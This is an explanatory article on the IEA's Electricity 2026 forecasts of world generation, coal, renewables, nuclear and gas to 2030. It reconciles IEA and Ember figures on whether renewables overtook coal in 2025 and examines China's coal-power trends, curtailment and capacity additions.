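# The supply outlook in the IEA's Electricity 2026 report: renewables, coal, nuclear, gas and emissions to 2030

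## What the report counts and what it forecasts to 2030

The International Energy Agency (IEA) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that gathers energy statistics, analyses fuel and electricity markets and advises governments on energy policy. It has 32 member countries, most of them European. China and India, which together will account for more than half of the growth in the world's electricity use to 2030, take part as association countries, a looser status than membership.

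The IEA's annual report on the world's electricity systems and markets includes forecasts of demand, supply and carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions for the world, its regions and selected countries. The latest edition, *Electricity 2026* (2026), came out on 6 February 2026. Its forecasts cover five years, to 2030, up from three in the previous edition. The two extra years probably make the forecasts less certain, since many of the solar and wind farms that will run in 2030 do not yet have a builder or a grid connection.

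The IEA expects the world to generate a little under a fifth more electricity in 2030 than in 2025, with renewables supplying most of the increase. It expects generation from gas and nuclear to grow more slowly, generation from coal to fall by about 4%, and CO2 emissions from power plants to stay roughly flat. It forecasts that renewables and nuclear together will produce about half of the world's electricity by 2030.

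### Output, capacity and demand

Nearly all the figures in this forecast are quantities of energy, in terawatt-hours (TWh). One TWh is a billion kilowatt-hours. Capacity, measured in gigawatts (GW), or millions of kilowatts, is the rate at which a plant can produce electricity at full power. A 1 GW plant that ran at full power through all 8,760 hours of a year would produce 8.76 TWh. Nuclear reactors can come fairly close to that, but solar panels fall far short because they produce nothing at night and little under heavy cloud.

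Recent solar growth illustrates the difference between capacity and output. The IEA's *In a volatile world, energy security takes centre stage*, the summary of its *World Energy Outlook 2025*, puts new solar capacity at around 540 GW a year. Running at full power day and night, that much capacity would produce about 4,730 TWh a year. Solar output rose by 620 TWh in 2025, about 13% of that amount, according to the IEA's *Renewables and nuclear keep growing and setting records*, the supply chapter of the electricity report. The comparison is crude, since panels installed in December 2025 added almost nothing to that year's output, but it shows why a gigawatt of solar capacity is not interchangeable with a gigawatt of nuclear capacity.

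Generation also differs from demand. The IEA puts world generation in 2025 at 32,001 TWh and demand at 28,199 TWh, a gap of about 3,800 TWh, or 12% of generation. Part of the gap is "own use", which the IEA's *Electricity information* (2023), a guide to its statistics, defines as the electricity and heat that a power station's auxiliary equipment consumes. Losses in power lines probably explain much of the rest. In the forecast, the gap narrows to about 11% of generation by 2030, perhaps because solar farms need very little electricity to run, whereas coal plants have to drive mills, pumps and fans. This edition is the first to leave own use out of the demand tables, so its demand figures are not exactly comparable with those in earlier editions.

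### How the IEA groups the sources

In its charts, the IEA divides generation into eight categories: coal, gas, nuclear, hydropower, wind, solar photovoltaic (PV), other renewables and other non-renewables. "Other renewables" covers bioenergy, geothermal and ocean energy, and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to focus sunlight and produce heat. "Other non-renewables" is mostly oil, along with waste and a few minor sources.

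The world table in the annex has only five rows because the IEA combines hydropower, wind, solar PV and other renewables into one. The report uses "low-emissions sources" to mean renewables plus nuclear power, and "variable renewables" to mean solar PV and wind, whose output depends on the weather.

### Forecasts and scenarios

The electricity report is easy to confuse with the IEA's better-known *World Energy Outlook*, which extends decades ahead and contains several scenarios, "none of which is a forecast", as the IEA puts it. The scenarios all start from the same data on energy supply and demand, markets, technology costs and policies, according to the IEA's *Scenarios in the World Energy Outlook 2025* (2025), but they differ in what happens next.

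The 2026 Outlook keeps three main scenarios, as Evans (2026) explains in *IEA*, an article for the climate publication Carbon Brief. The Current Policies Scenario is based on laws and measures already in place and makes cautious assumptions about how fast new technologies spread. The Stated Policies Scenario adds policies that governments have formally proposed but not yet adopted, without assuming that governments meet their aspirational targets. The Net Zero Emissions by 2050 Scenario starts with a climate goal and works back to what would have to happen to meet it.

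A scenario is therefore conditional, and events cannot easily prove it wrong. If governments change their policies, outcomes will differ from the Current Policies Scenario, but the IEA did not predict that policies would stay the same. *Electricity 2026* is easier to prove wrong because it contains a single forecast, with one figure for each source in 2030 that the IEA expects to be right.

The forecast still depends on several assumptions. The IEA assumes a moderate recovery in European industry. It warns that the fall in American coal power depends heavily on how many old plants close on schedule. Its gas forecasts for China and India rely on liquefied natural gas (LNG), which is gas cooled to a liquid for shipping, becoming cheaper. The LNG assumption came into doubt within weeks, and by July 2026 the agency expected no growth in gas-fired output that year.

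### The world table

The output figures and growth rates below are the IEA's, from the annex to *Electricity 2026*. The changes and shares are calculated from them. Average annual growth is the compound rate from 2025 to 2030.

| Source | 2024 (TWh) | 2025 (TWh) | 2030 (TWh) | Change 2025–2030 (TWh) | Average annual growth | Share in 2025 | Share in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 9,858 | 10,734 | 16,059 | +5,325 | 8.4% | 33.5% | 42.4% |
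| Coal | 10,788 | 10,760 | 10,284 | −476 | −0.9% | 33.6% | 27.2% |
| Gas | 6,777 | 6,805 | 7,731 | +926 | 2.6% | 21.3% | 20.4% |
| Nuclear | 2,817 | 2,850 | 3,279 | +429 | 2.8% | 8.9% | 8.7% |
| Other non-renewables | 866 | 852 | 521 | −331 | −9.4% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| Total | 31,106 | 32,001 | 37,875 | +5,874 | 3.4% | 100% | 100% |

The rows do not always add up exactly to the totals because of rounding. The 2025 column is also preliminary, and by July the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026) put world demand for that year at 28,600 TWh, about 400 TWh above the February figure.

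Rising demand drives the growth in the bottom row. World demand rose by 4.4% in 2024, a year of severe heatwaves, and by 3.0% in 2025. The IEA expects it to rise by 3.6% a year from 2026 to 2030, against 2.8% a year over the past decade. That would take demand from 28,199 TWh to 33,594 TWh, an increase of about 5,400 TWh, which is more than twice what the European Union uses in a year today. Nearly 80% of the growth comes from emerging economies, and China alone accounts for close to half, according to the report's executive summary, *Electricity demand is set to grow strongly through 2030*. The remaining fifth comes from advanced economies, where demand is rising again after 15 years of stagnation. Buildings, a category in which the IEA includes air conditioning, heat pumps and data centres, account for about half of the worldwide increase. Industry also uses more, and electric vehicles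 push transport's share of the growth above 10%.

### Which sources supply the growth

Annual world generation rises by 5,874 TWh between 2025 and 2030. Renewables add 5,325 TWh, gas 926 TWh and nuclear power 429 TWh. These gains total 6,680 TWh, about 800 TWh more than the overall increase, because coal generation falls by 476 TWh and generation from other non-renewables, chiefly oil, falls by 331 TWh.

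The IEA states that renewables, gas and nuclear power will together meet all additional demand. Gas contributes a small but necessary part, because the IEA forecasts that renewables and nuclear power will grow by 5,754 TWh, which covers 98% of the increase. It expects generation from coal, gas and other non-renewables, excluding nuclear, to rise by only about 120 TWh over five years, from 18,417 TWh in 2025 to 18,536 TWh in 2030, as the mix shifts from coal and oil towards gas.

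In 2025, however, renewables and nuclear power grew slightly more than total generation, by 909 TWh compared with 895 TWh in the annex figures. The IEA's later *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026) confirms that low-emissions sources grew by more than the total. But demand grew fairly slowly in 2025. *Electricity 2026* forecasts that generation will rise by an average of 1,175 TWh a year, so low-emissions sources will have to grow considerably faster to keep up.

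The IEA forecasts that renewable output will rise by an average of 1,065 TWh a year, about a fifth more than the 876 TWh added in 2025. Because the total is now larger, this is a lower percentage growth rate, 8.4% a year compared with 9.6% in 2024 and 8.9% in 2025. The agency expects solar PV to add a little over 600 TWh a year, about what it added in 2025, so most of the extra growth has to come from wind, which it expects to grow by around 10% a year. Some of the extra may be a recovery from 2025, when low wind speeds in Europe and weak hydropower in several regions held back growth.

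### How the shares change

Low-emissions sources produced 13,584 TWh in 2025, or 42% of total generation. The IEA forecasts that they will produce 19,338 TWh in 2030, or 51%, which it rounds to 50% or "around half" in its text. Renewables account for the whole gain in share. Nuclear output also rises, but slightly more slowly than total generation, so its share falls from 8.9% to 8.7%.

Half of the 2030 total is about 18,940 TWh, and the forecast for low-emissions sources is some 400 TWh above that. If these sources grew 7% less than expected and fossil plants made up the difference, the low-emissions share would be almost exactly half. A modest shortfall in wind or solar would be enough to miss the 50% milestone, although the overall trend would hardly change.

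Coal's share of generation is forecast to fall from 34% in 2025 to 27% in 2030, mainly because total generation grows. Coal output drops by only 4.4% over the five years. If coal plants produced as much in 2030 as in 2025, their share would still drop to 28.4%, so about four fifths of the fall comes from the larger total and one fifth from coal plants running less. Coal's effect on the climate depends on its output, and the world is still forecast to generate more than 10,000 TWh a year from coal at the end of the decade.

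### The largest group and the largest single source

The IEA forecasts that renewables combined will have the highest share of world generation in 2030, producing 16,059 TWh, over 50% more than coal. It also forecasts that coal will remain the largest single source when each fuel or technology is counted separately.

The IEA expects coal to generate 10,284 TWh in 2030, far more than any single renewable source. It expects solar PV, the largest renewable source by then, to overtake wind and nuclear power by 2026 and hydropower by 2029, and to grow from around 8% of world generation in 2025 to 15% in 2030. That share of the 37,875 TWh total is roughly 5,700 TWh, a little more than half of coal's output and well below gas at 7,731 TWh. Solar and wind together reach 27%, which leaves about 12% for wind, or some 4,500 TWh.

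In 2030, solar is forecast to generate about 4,600 TWh less than coal. If solar kept adding slightly more than 600 TWh a year and coal kept losing about 95 TWh a year, solar would take first place from coal around 2036 or 2037. This is a simple extrapolation, not an IEA forecast.

When the IEA writes that renewables are overtaking coal, it means all renewables combined. In its February figures for 2025, they still generated 26 TWh less than coal, out of total generation of 32,001 TWh.

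## Renewables against coal in 2025: two counts of a near tie

In the IEA's February figures for 2025, coal led renewables by 26 TWh, about as much electricity as the world generates in seven hours. A gap that small could easily disappear as late statistics arrive, and renewables are already ahead in a second count.

The second count comes from Ember, a think tank that compiles electricity data and argues for a faster move to clean power. Its *Global Electricity Review 2026* (Fulghum, Suarez and colleagues, 2026) puts renewable generation in 2025 at 10,730 TWh, 254 TWh more than coal's 10,476 TWh. By this count, renewables passed coal for the first time since 1919, when hydropower briefly did so in an electricity system nearly 300 times smaller. The IEA expects renewables to pass coal in 2026.

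The two organisations' figures differ by only 4 TWh for renewables but by 284 TWh for coal, so their disagreement over the date comes almost entirely from coal. In the table below, Ember's figures for renewables and coal are the published ones. Ember's other figures are calculated from the percentage shares in its review, so they are approximate, and the world total could be off by about 50 TWh.

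| Source, 2025 | IEA, February (TWh) | Ember, April (TWh) | IEA minus Ember (TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewables | 10,734 | 10,730 | +4 |
| Coal | 10,760 | 10,476 | +284 |
| Gas | 6,805 | about 6,920 | about −115 |
| Nuclear and other non-renewables | 3,702 | about 3,620 | about +80 |
| Total | 32,001 | about 31,750 | about +250 |

### Why the coal totals differ

A mismatch between gross and net output probably doesn't explain the difference between the two counts. Gross output includes the electricity a plant uses itself, and net output excludes it. Ember aims for gross figures throughout, according to its *Data Methodology*. The IEA's generation total appears to be gross too, since plants' own use makes up part of the gap between its generation and demand figures. Ember's standard conversion between net and gross is 6% for thermal plants, which burn fuel, and 1% for other plants. If one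 count were gross and the other net, the coal totals would therefore differ by more than 600 TWh and the renewable totals by more than 100 TWh, which doesn't match the actual differences.

Industrial waste gases are a better candidate. Blast furnaces and coke ovens give off gases that many steelworks burn to generate electricity. Ember counts this output as "other fossil" rather than coal. The IEA's monthly statistics have a category called "coal and coal products", according to Transanchor's *IEA country data · 2025*, an unofficial copy of the agency's notes. In energy statistics, "coal products" usually include these gases. If the IEA's February table follows the same practice, its coal total will be higher than Ember's for the same plants.

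But reclassifying output does not change the world total, and Ember's total is about 250 TWh lower than the IEA's. Ember's "other fossil" category should also be much larger than the IEA's nearest equivalent, but it does not seem to be. Fulghum and colleagues report that other fossil generation fell by 12 TWh, or 1.4%, which implies a level of roughly 850 TWh, compared with the IEA's 852 TWh for other non-renewables. Waste gases could still explain part of the gap if Ember also counts less oil-fired output than the IEA does, but probably not most of it.

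Ember, whose gas total is about 115 TWh higher than the IEA's, may count as gas some of the electricity that the IEA counts as coal. Both organisations have to estimate the split between fuels where governments publish only a combined figure for thermal plants. China matters most because it generates more than half of the world's coal power, and an error of about 5% there would account for the whole 284 TWh. In *China Methodology* (2026), Ember describes how it divides China's monthly thermal total using outside estimates of daily output, scaled to annual figures from the Energy Institute. The IEA makes its own estimate of the monthly split.

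Ember's count may also omit some coal plants. Smelters and factories often run their own power stations, known as captive plants, which do not always appear in national statistics. Ember notes that Indonesia's annual figures exclude captive coal plants. It suspects that nickel works there generate a lot of unreported electricity, because industrial coal use has risen without a matching rise in reported output. Missing plants would be consistent with the table, since they would lower Ember's coal and world totals without changing its renewables total. But they probably don't explain the whole difference. Even if gas accounts for 115 TWh of it, the remaining 170 TWh would require about 28 GW of coal plants running 70% of the time, which seems too much for one country's nickel industry. Missing plants also explain part of the difference only if the IEA counts plants that the Indonesian statistics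 omit.

Late reporting can explain only about 35 TWh of the 284 TWh gap between the two coal totals for 2025. Ember had 2025 data for 91 countries, which make up 93% of world demand, and estimated the rest from past trends. Its 2025 figures are provisional even for the countries that reported, because it adds the change shown in monthly data to the latest annual total for each fuel. But most of the gap was already there in 2024, a year for which Ember had full annual statistics for most countries. Its coal total for that year works out at 10,539 TWh, which is 249 TWh below the IEA's 10,788 TWh.

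The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* is an annual compilation that the oil company BP used to produce. Its 2026 edition also puts renewables ahead of coal in 2025, according to *Fossil generation ‘substituted’ by renewables in 2025 amid electricity tipping point* (Creamer, 2026). This is weak support for Ember's date, because the Energy Institute produced the review in partnership with Ember, and Ember takes its annual data for many of the largest power systems from the Energy Institute. An omission in one publication would therefore probably appear in the other.

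The partners' figures still differ. The review has world generation rising by 940 TWh in 2025, according to Evans and Nam (2026) in *Six charts show how clean power was world’s largest source*, a Carbon Brief article. Ember's April figure of 849 TWh is for the rise in demand, which it calculates from generation and trade. The IEA's February tables show generation rising by 895 TWh. The highest and lowest of these figures differ by about 90 TWh, more than three times the 26 TWh by which coal led in the IEA's count.

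The cause of the gap between the two coal totals is unsettled. Ember's methods documents explain how it calculates its total but do not reconcile it with the IEA's. The most likely cause seems to be a mixture of waste gases, different fuel splits and captive plants missing from Ember's count. Whether electricity from blast-furnace gas counts as coal power is a matter of convention, so neither total is wrong insofar as waste gases explain the gap. If Ember has missed coal plants, its lead for renewables is too large, but those plants would have to generate more than 250 TWh to reverse it.

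### Record solar growth in a weak year for wind and water

The two organisations agree much more closely on what changed during 2025. Ember estimates that renewable output rose by about 850 TWh. Solar supplied three quarters of that, or 636 TWh, which was a third more than the previous record increase of 479 TWh in 2024. The IEA's figures for solar growth are smaller, at 450 TWh in 2024 and 620 TWh in 2025, but it also calls the 2025 increase the largest ever.

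Part of the rise came from the 582 GW of panels installed worldwide during 2024, which had their first full year of output in 2025. Another 647 GW followed during 2025, by Fulghum and colleagues' count, and much of its effect will show up only in 2026. These figures are the panels' direct-current ratings. Capacity at the grid connection is lower, because panels typically have 1.2 to 1.3 times the capacity of the equipment that links them to the grid. More than half of the extra solar output was in China, with the United States and the European Union far behind.

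Wind output grew by 205 TWh, slightly more than in 2024 but well short of the record 265 TWh in 2021. Hydropower grew by only 3 TWh, or 0.1%. Wetter conditions raised output in China and India, but output fell by 25 TWh in Brazil, 17 TWh in Türkiye and 43 TWh in the European Union, where dry weather in the Alps contributed to the decline. All other renewables together, mainly bioenergy, added less than 10 TWh.

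The weather probably decided which source came first in the IEA's count. Renewables fell short of coal by 26 TWh, which is less than the European Union's loss of hydropower alone. In India, however, the weather helped renewables. A mild year reduced the need for cooling and heating, and a strong monsoon filled reservoirs, so coal plants ran less than they otherwise would have. Without that help, coal would have finished further ahead in the IEA's figures, and Ember's lead for renewables would have been smaller.

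Ember and the IEA also disagree about when solar passed wind. The IEA expects this to happen in 2026, but Ember's figures put solar ahead in 2025, with 2,778 TWh against about 2,710 TWh for wind. Aris (2026) reports in *Renewables top global energy growth for first time in 2025* that the Energy Institute's review also has solar ahead, with 8.7% of world generation against 8.4% for wind.

Definitions may explain some of this. Ember's solar category includes concentrated solar power, which the IEA counts under other renewables. Ember also adds its own estimates of rooftop output where official statistics miss it, including 22 TWh from rooftop and other small systems in India in 2025. The IEA puts solar at around 8% of generation. If that means less than 8.5%, its figure is below 2,720 TWh, at least 58 TWh short of Ember's. Since the two totals for renewables are almost identical, the IEA must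 count correspondingly more wind, hydropower or bioenergy. The 4 TWh agreement on renewables is therefore partly a coincidence and doesn't show that both organisations measured each source that precisely.

### The IEA's revisions and the evidence for 2026

The IEA has updated its 2025 estimates twice since February. The *Global Energy Review 2026*, published in April, reported that coal output fell by around 0.5%, after the IEA had earlier described it as relatively flat, and that renewables grew by around 8.5%, down from 8.9% in the February tables. The IEA also lowered its estimate of the increase in solar output to about 600 TWh. Renewables and coal each had 34% of world generation, with coal still the largest source.

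Applying those percentages to the February figures for 2024 gives about 10,730 TWh for coal and 10,700 TWh for renewables. The gap is again a few tens of TWh, small enough that it could be due to rounding in the percentages. The April revision also brought the IEA closer to Ember on the direction of coal power. The IEA's 0.5% fall is about 54 TWh, compared with 63 TWh in Ember's count, so the two now disagree mainly on the level from which coal power fell in 2025.

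In its July update, the IEA described renewables and coal as nearly equal in 2025 and gave renewables a share of 33%. The share could be lower even if the estimate of renewable output had not changed, because the agency had by then raised its estimate of world demand by about 400 TWh. If generation went up by the same amount, 10,734 TWh of renewable output would be 33.1% of the new total.

The July update forecasts that renewables will grow by more than 8% in 2026 and overtake coal during the year. Growth of 8% would take them to roughly 11,600 TWh. Coal output would have to rise by more than 830 TWh to stay ahead. The largest annual increase on record for any source is 719 TWh, by coal in 2021 as economies recovered from the pandemic. The IEA expects coal output to rise in 2026 because gas has become expensive, but nothing in its update suggests a rise on that scale.

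Monthly data for 2026 point the same way, although they do not yet allow a worldwide comparison of renewables and coal. The most recent figures come from *Monthly clean energy highlights* (Myllyvirta, 2026), a review for the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air that uses data retrieved from Ember's database on 18 November. China's thermal output fell slightly in the year to October. Fossil generation in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, fell by 0.6% in the first nine months. India burned far more coal in October than a year earlier, after a weak monsoon cut hydropower and raised demand. With China and the OECD both slightly down, it is hard to see where an extra 830 TWh of coal generation could come from.

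Wind and solar generated 531 TWh worldwide in April 2026, against 477 TWh for gas, according to *Clean Energy is Now the World's Preferred Source of New Energy*, a newsletter article (Leahy, 2026). It was the first month in which the two together generated more than gas. The article gives no figure for coal, but 2025 averages allow a rough comparison. Hydropower, bioenergy and the other renewables averaged about 436 TWh a month that year in Ember's data, and coal plants averaged 873 TWh. If those renewables matched their average in April, all renewables together produced about 967 TWh. Hydropower may well have been below its average, since many rivers peak later in the year, but total output from renewables other than wind and solar would have had to be more than a fifth below average for coal, at its own average, to match the renewable total.

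April is a favourable month for renewables in this comparison, because days in the northern hemisphere are longer and there is little need for heating or cooling. Similar seasonal effects appeared in 2025, when Ember's *Global Electricity Mid-Year Insights 2025* (2025) found that renewables had overtaken coal in the first half of the year. A lead over one month or half-year is weaker evidence than an annual total, which does not exist yet for 2026. Renewables are very probably ahead of coal in 2026, but the case still rests on forecasts and partial data.

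### What the crossing means for coal use

In Ember's figures, coal generated about 660 TWh more than renewables in 2024 and 254 TWh less in 2025, a swing of about 915 TWh. Growth in renewables accounts for 93% of that swing and the fall in coal output for 7%. If coal plants had generated as much in 2025 as in 2024, renewables would still have been ahead by about 190 TWh.

From 2015 to 2025, coal's share of world generation fell from 38.7% to 33.0%, while the share of renewables rose from 23.0% to 33.8%. Yet Ember records 2025 as the first fall in coal output since 2020, so coal generation rose every year from 2021 to 2024.

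Coal is also used outside power generation. Evans and Nam report from the Energy Institute's review that the world's total coal supply rose by 0.7% in 2025 to a record 166 exajoules (one exajoule is about 278 TWh), even though coal-fired generation fell slightly. Steelmaking, cement, chemicals and heating probably took the extra coal. Electricity meets only about 22% of the world's final energy use (the energy that reaches households, vehicles and businesses), so changing how it is generated leaves much of the world's fuel use unchanged.

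The IEA expects renewables to overtake coal in 2026 even as coal-fired output increases. It also expects world coal demand to rise by 1.2% to a record that year, according to *IEA's Coal Mid-Year Update 2026* (2026), a summary of the agency's September report by the campaign group Japan Beyond Coal. Demand might rise again in 2027 if the Strait of Hormuz, the shipping route out of the Persian Gulf, remains closed to LNG tankers and gas stays expensive.

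The effect of renewables on coal should be measured against the coal that plants would have burned without them. Fulghum and colleagues estimate that fossil generation in 2025 would have been 30% higher if wind and solar had not grown since 2000. That figure holds only if demand would have been the same and fossil plants would have supplied all the missing electricity. Some countries might instead have built more nuclear plants or dams, or used less electricity because it cost more, so 30% is probably nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle. But there is little doubt that wind and solar kept fossil generation lower than it would otherwise have been, since demand rose by 849 TWh in 2025 and something had to meet it.

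Renewables generate more electricity than coal in every region except Asia. They passed coal in Europe in 2013, in Oceania in 2023 and in Africa in 2025. In Asia, coal still supplies 52% of electricity and renewables 32%. Asia also generates 82% of the world's coal power, so whether coal output falls after renewables overtake it worldwide depends mostly on Asia, and above all on China.

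## China: new demand met without more coal

Fulghum and colleagues put China's coal-fired output in 2025 at 5,757 TWh, or 55% of the world total. The IEA expects Chinese demand to rise from 9,639 TWh in 2025 to 12,250 TWh in 2030, which is about 2,600 TWh of the 5,400 TWh increase worldwide.

From 2018 to 2024, China's coal-fired output grew by 3.9% a year. The IEA expects it to decline by less than 0.5% a year. If the old growth rate continued, Chinese coal plants would generate about 1,200 TWh more in 2030 than in 2025, and world coal-fired output would rise by at least 700 TWh instead of falling by 476 TWh.

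The forecast fall in coal-fired generation comes mainly from Europe and the Americas. The IEA expects generation from coal in the Asia Pacific region to barely change, from 8,828 TWh in 2025 to 8,842 TWh in 2030. China contributes mostly by no longer increasing its coal-fired generation.

### Why coal output fell in 2025

China trades little electricity with its neighbours, so it has to generate nearly all the electricity it uses. Fossil generation therefore rises when demand grows by more than low-emissions output, and falls when demand grows by less. Gas supplies only about 3% of China's electricity, so most of the change is in coal generation.

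According to Ember, China's electricity demand grew by 503 TWh in 2025, while low-emissions output grew by 561 TWh. Fossil generation fell by 56 TWh, close to the 58 TWh difference. Coal generation fell slightly more than total fossil generation because gas output rose.

| China | Change in 2025, IEA | Change in 2025, Ember (TWh) | Average annual growth to 2030, IEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand | +5.1% | +503 | 4.9% |
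| Solar | +43% | +336 | over 19% |
| Wind | +12% | +138 | about 13% |
| Hydropower | +2.8% | +45 | not stated |
| Nuclear | +7.7% | +37 | 5.9% |
| Gas | about +2% | +14 | about 5% |
| Coal | −1.2% | −71 | decline of less than 0.5% |

Other counts show a larger fall in coal generation. Myllyvirta (2026), in *Coal power drops in China and India for first time*, put it at 1.6%, or 90 TWh. The China Electricity Council, the power industry's trade association, put it at 1.9%, according to an AFP report on TerraDaily. The counts all show a fall, but they differ by up to about 40 TWh, which is more than the IEA expects coal generation to fall in a typical year before 2030. It may therefore be hard to tell a slow decline from a slow rise until well afterwards.

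Before 2025, fossil generation last fell in 2015, when an economic downturn held demand growth to 19 TWh, or 0.3%. The 2025 fall is better evidence of a lasting change because demand grew by 5%. Slower demand growth still contributed to the fall. Demand had grown by 7% in 2024, and the same rate in 2025 would have added about 640 TWh on the IEA's figures, more than that year's record growth in low-emissions output.

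### How the forecast keeps coal flat

The IEA expects renewables and nuclear power to meet all of China's additional demand to 2030. It forecasts that solar generation will grow by 320 to 360 TWh every year, compared with an increase of 360 TWh in 2025 by its own count, and that wind will grow by 13% a year. It expects renewables' share of generation to rise from 37% to nearly 50% and coal's share to fall from 55% to 43%.

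Wind has to meet a growing share of new demand through 2030. At 4.9% a year, demand grows by about 470 TWh in 2026 and about 570 TWh in 2030, because the base is larger. Solar adds roughly the same amount each year, so wind has to cover most of the extra 100 TWh. If wind grows at 13% a year from about 1,135 TWh in 2025, the level in Ember's data, it adds about 150 TWh in 2026 and 240 TWh in 2030. That increase of about 90 TWh nearly covers the extra demand growth.

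The margin between growth in low-emissions supply and growth in demand is thin throughout. In 2026, the forecast growth rates imply about 340 TWh more from solar, 150 TWh from wind and 30 TWh from new reactors. That totals 520 TWh, while demand grows by 470 TWh. Part of the remaining 50 TWh has to cover grid losses and power stations' own use. The margin also varies with rainfall, which affects hydropower output.

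### What one extra percentage point of demand does

One percent of China's 2025 electricity demand is 96 TWh. If demand grew by 5.9% in a year instead of 4.9%, wind and solar farms could not generate more in response, except where the grid had been curtailing their output, and nuclear reactors already run nearly all the time. If coal plants supplied the whole extra 96 TWh, their output would rise by about 70 TWh, or 1.2%, instead of falling by 25 TWh, in line with the forecast of a plateau.

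Even if demand growth returned to 4.9% the next year, coal plants would still have to supply the extra 96 TWh, and eliminating it at 25 TWh a year would take about four years. If demand grew by 5.9% in all five years, China would use about 600 TWh more in 2030 than the IEA expects, which is more than the fall in coal-fired generation that the IEA forecasts for the whole world.

By the same arithmetic, coal output would fall by about 120 TWh, or 2%, in a single year if demand grew by 3.9%.

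Several sources of demand could plausibly move the total by a percentage point. The IEA expects light manufacturing and other non-heavy industry to use close to 1,000 TWh more by 2030, although overcapacity is already forcing some producers of solar materials to cut back. Vehicle charging accounts for about a tenth of the forecast growth in demand. Myllyvirta (2026) reports in *China’s quarterly CO2 falls 3% in largest drop since Covid* that electricity use for charging rose by 53% in the third quarter of 2026 because drivers used their existing electric cars much more.

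### Why China still builds coal plants

Developers commissioned 21 GW of coal capacity in the first half of 2025 and started or restarted construction on 46 GW more. Most of these projects stem from a surge in permits in 2022 and 2023, and the IEA expects them to keep completions high through 2027. Few old plants are closing. China had aimed to retire 30 GW between 2020 and 2025, according to The Daily Star's *China sees surge in coal power* (2025), but the IEA counts only 16 GW retired since 2021.

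Peak demand explains much of the coal plant construction. China's load reached a record 1,508 GW in July 2025, and the China Electricity Council expects a peak of 1,570 to 1,630 GW in 2026, according to The Nation, a Thai newspaper. Solar panels contribute nothing to a peak after dark. The council expects China to add more than 400 GW of capacity of all kinds in 2026, but only about 100 GW of effective generating capability, roughly equal to the growth in peak load, according to Liao's report on the forecast, *中电联发布2026年电力供需预测报告* (2026). Planners worried about shortages on hot evenings therefore still see a use for coal plants, even ones that stand idle for much of the year.

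Adding coal capacity does not necessarily increase coal generation. Liao's figures imply a coal fleet of about 1,330 GW at the end of 2026, which at full power could generate around 11,700 TWh a year, twice what China's coal plants produced in 2025. The existing fleet could supply a rebound in coal power. The more immediate risk is that new plants make it harder for wind and solar to displace coal.

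Contracts are one reason coal plants don't cut back more when the wind picks up. Wholesale buyers generally have to arrange 80% of their purchases through medium- and long-term contracts, although regulators have allowed 60% in provinces where renewables supply more than 40% of electricity. A coal plant that has sold its output months ahead has less reason to reduce it. Qi Qin, an analyst at the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), argues in The Daily Star that such contracts, together with payments for being available, keep many plants running at high output. Availability payments should matter less for output, since a plant earns them whether it runs or not, but they help keep open plants that might otherwise close.

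### The new way of paying for wind and solar

Until June 2025, new wind and solar farms in China received a fixed price for their electricity. Now they compete in auctions for contracts for difference. Under these contracts, a farm sells at the market price, receives a top-up when that price is below the level set in the auction, and pays back the excess when it is above. The IEA expects the change to narrow developers' profits.

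Developers rushed to finish projects before the deadline. China added 316 GW of solar capacity (measured at the grid connection) and 119 GW of wind in 2025. More than a quarter of the combined total was added in May. Fulghum and colleagues note that additions held up better in the second half of the year than many had expected.

China's renewable additions have slowed. The country added 117 GW of renewable capacity in the first half of 2026, according to TechNode's *China’s renewable energy generation surpasses 40% of total power output* (2026), about as much as the wind and solar capacity developers connected in May 2025 alone. The China Electricity Council still expected more than 300 GW for the whole of 2026.

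A rough estimate suggests that China needs to build at least 350 GW of wind and solar capacity a year for the IEA's forecast to hold. That is well below the 435 GW added in 2025 but above the minimum the council expected for 2026. In 2025 China's wind and solar farms generated about 1.4 TWh per gigawatt of capacity, so 300 GW would add roughly 415 TWh in a full year of operation. The forecast requires about 490 TWh more from wind and solar in 2026 and a larger increase each year after that. The estimate is rough because wind farms generate considerably more per gigawatt than solar farms, so a shift towards wind would raise the average.

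### Wasted wind and solar output

Between the first eleven months of 2024 and the same months of 2025, China's reported curtailment rate rose from 3% to 5.2% for solar and from 3.7% to 5.7% for wind. Curtailment is output that wind and solar farms could have generated but held back, here because the grid could not carry it or the power system could not use it.

Curtailment rates then rose much further. In the first half of 2026, farms delivered 90.9% of their available wind output and 91.4% of their available solar output, according to China Daily's *Integration of coal, new energy steers green push* (2026). The remaining 9% or so amounted to some 120 TWh in six months. At the curtailment rates of a year earlier, wind and solar farms would have delivered about 34 TWh more. That is more than the forecast annual fall in coal output, so a rise of a few percentage points in curtailment is enough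 to cancel the decline.

Coal plants contribute to the problem because they cannot run below a minimum output without shutting down, and the system needs them again in the evening. From 2021 to 2025, plant owners modified 485 GW of coal capacity to run more flexibly, but an industry planner quoted in China Daily says lowering the minimum further would raise costs sharply.

Batteries can also reduce curtailment. China installed a record 66 GW of new storage in 2025, with a capacity of 189 GWh. If those batteries charged fully from surplus power once a day, they could absorb nearly 70 TWh a year. That is less than a third of the about 240 TWh that would be curtailed each year at the rate of early 2026, and it assumes every battery is in the right place. The government aims for more than 180 GW of storage by 2027, up from 74 GW in 2024.

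### What happened in 2026

In July the IEA forecast that China's electricity demand would grow by 5.5% in 2026, or about 530 TWh, after growing by 5.2% in 2025. Solar, wind and nuclear power would add slightly less, 520 TWh, at the pace of the February forecast. Coal output would then be flat or rising unless hydropower had a good year.

Coal supplied 49.7% of China's electricity in the first half of 2026, the first time its share had been below half. Xing Yiteng, an official at China's National Energy Administration, gave the widely repeated figure at a press conference on 30 July, according to Xinhua's *China's coal-fired power output share falls below 50 pct for first time* (2026). Coal plants generated 2,500 TWh in the half-year, and renewables accounted for 41.2% of the total.

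Chinese officials' figure of 49.7% probably uses a narrower definition of coal power than the IEA's 55% for 2025, perhaps leaving out plants that burn industrial waste gases. Coal plants generated more than a year earlier, whereas a fall in share from 55% to 49.7% would have required them to generate about 5% less when total output grew by 4% or 5%. Later official figures imply a share of roughly 51% in the first nine months of 2025, so the underlying decline is closer to two percentage points than five.

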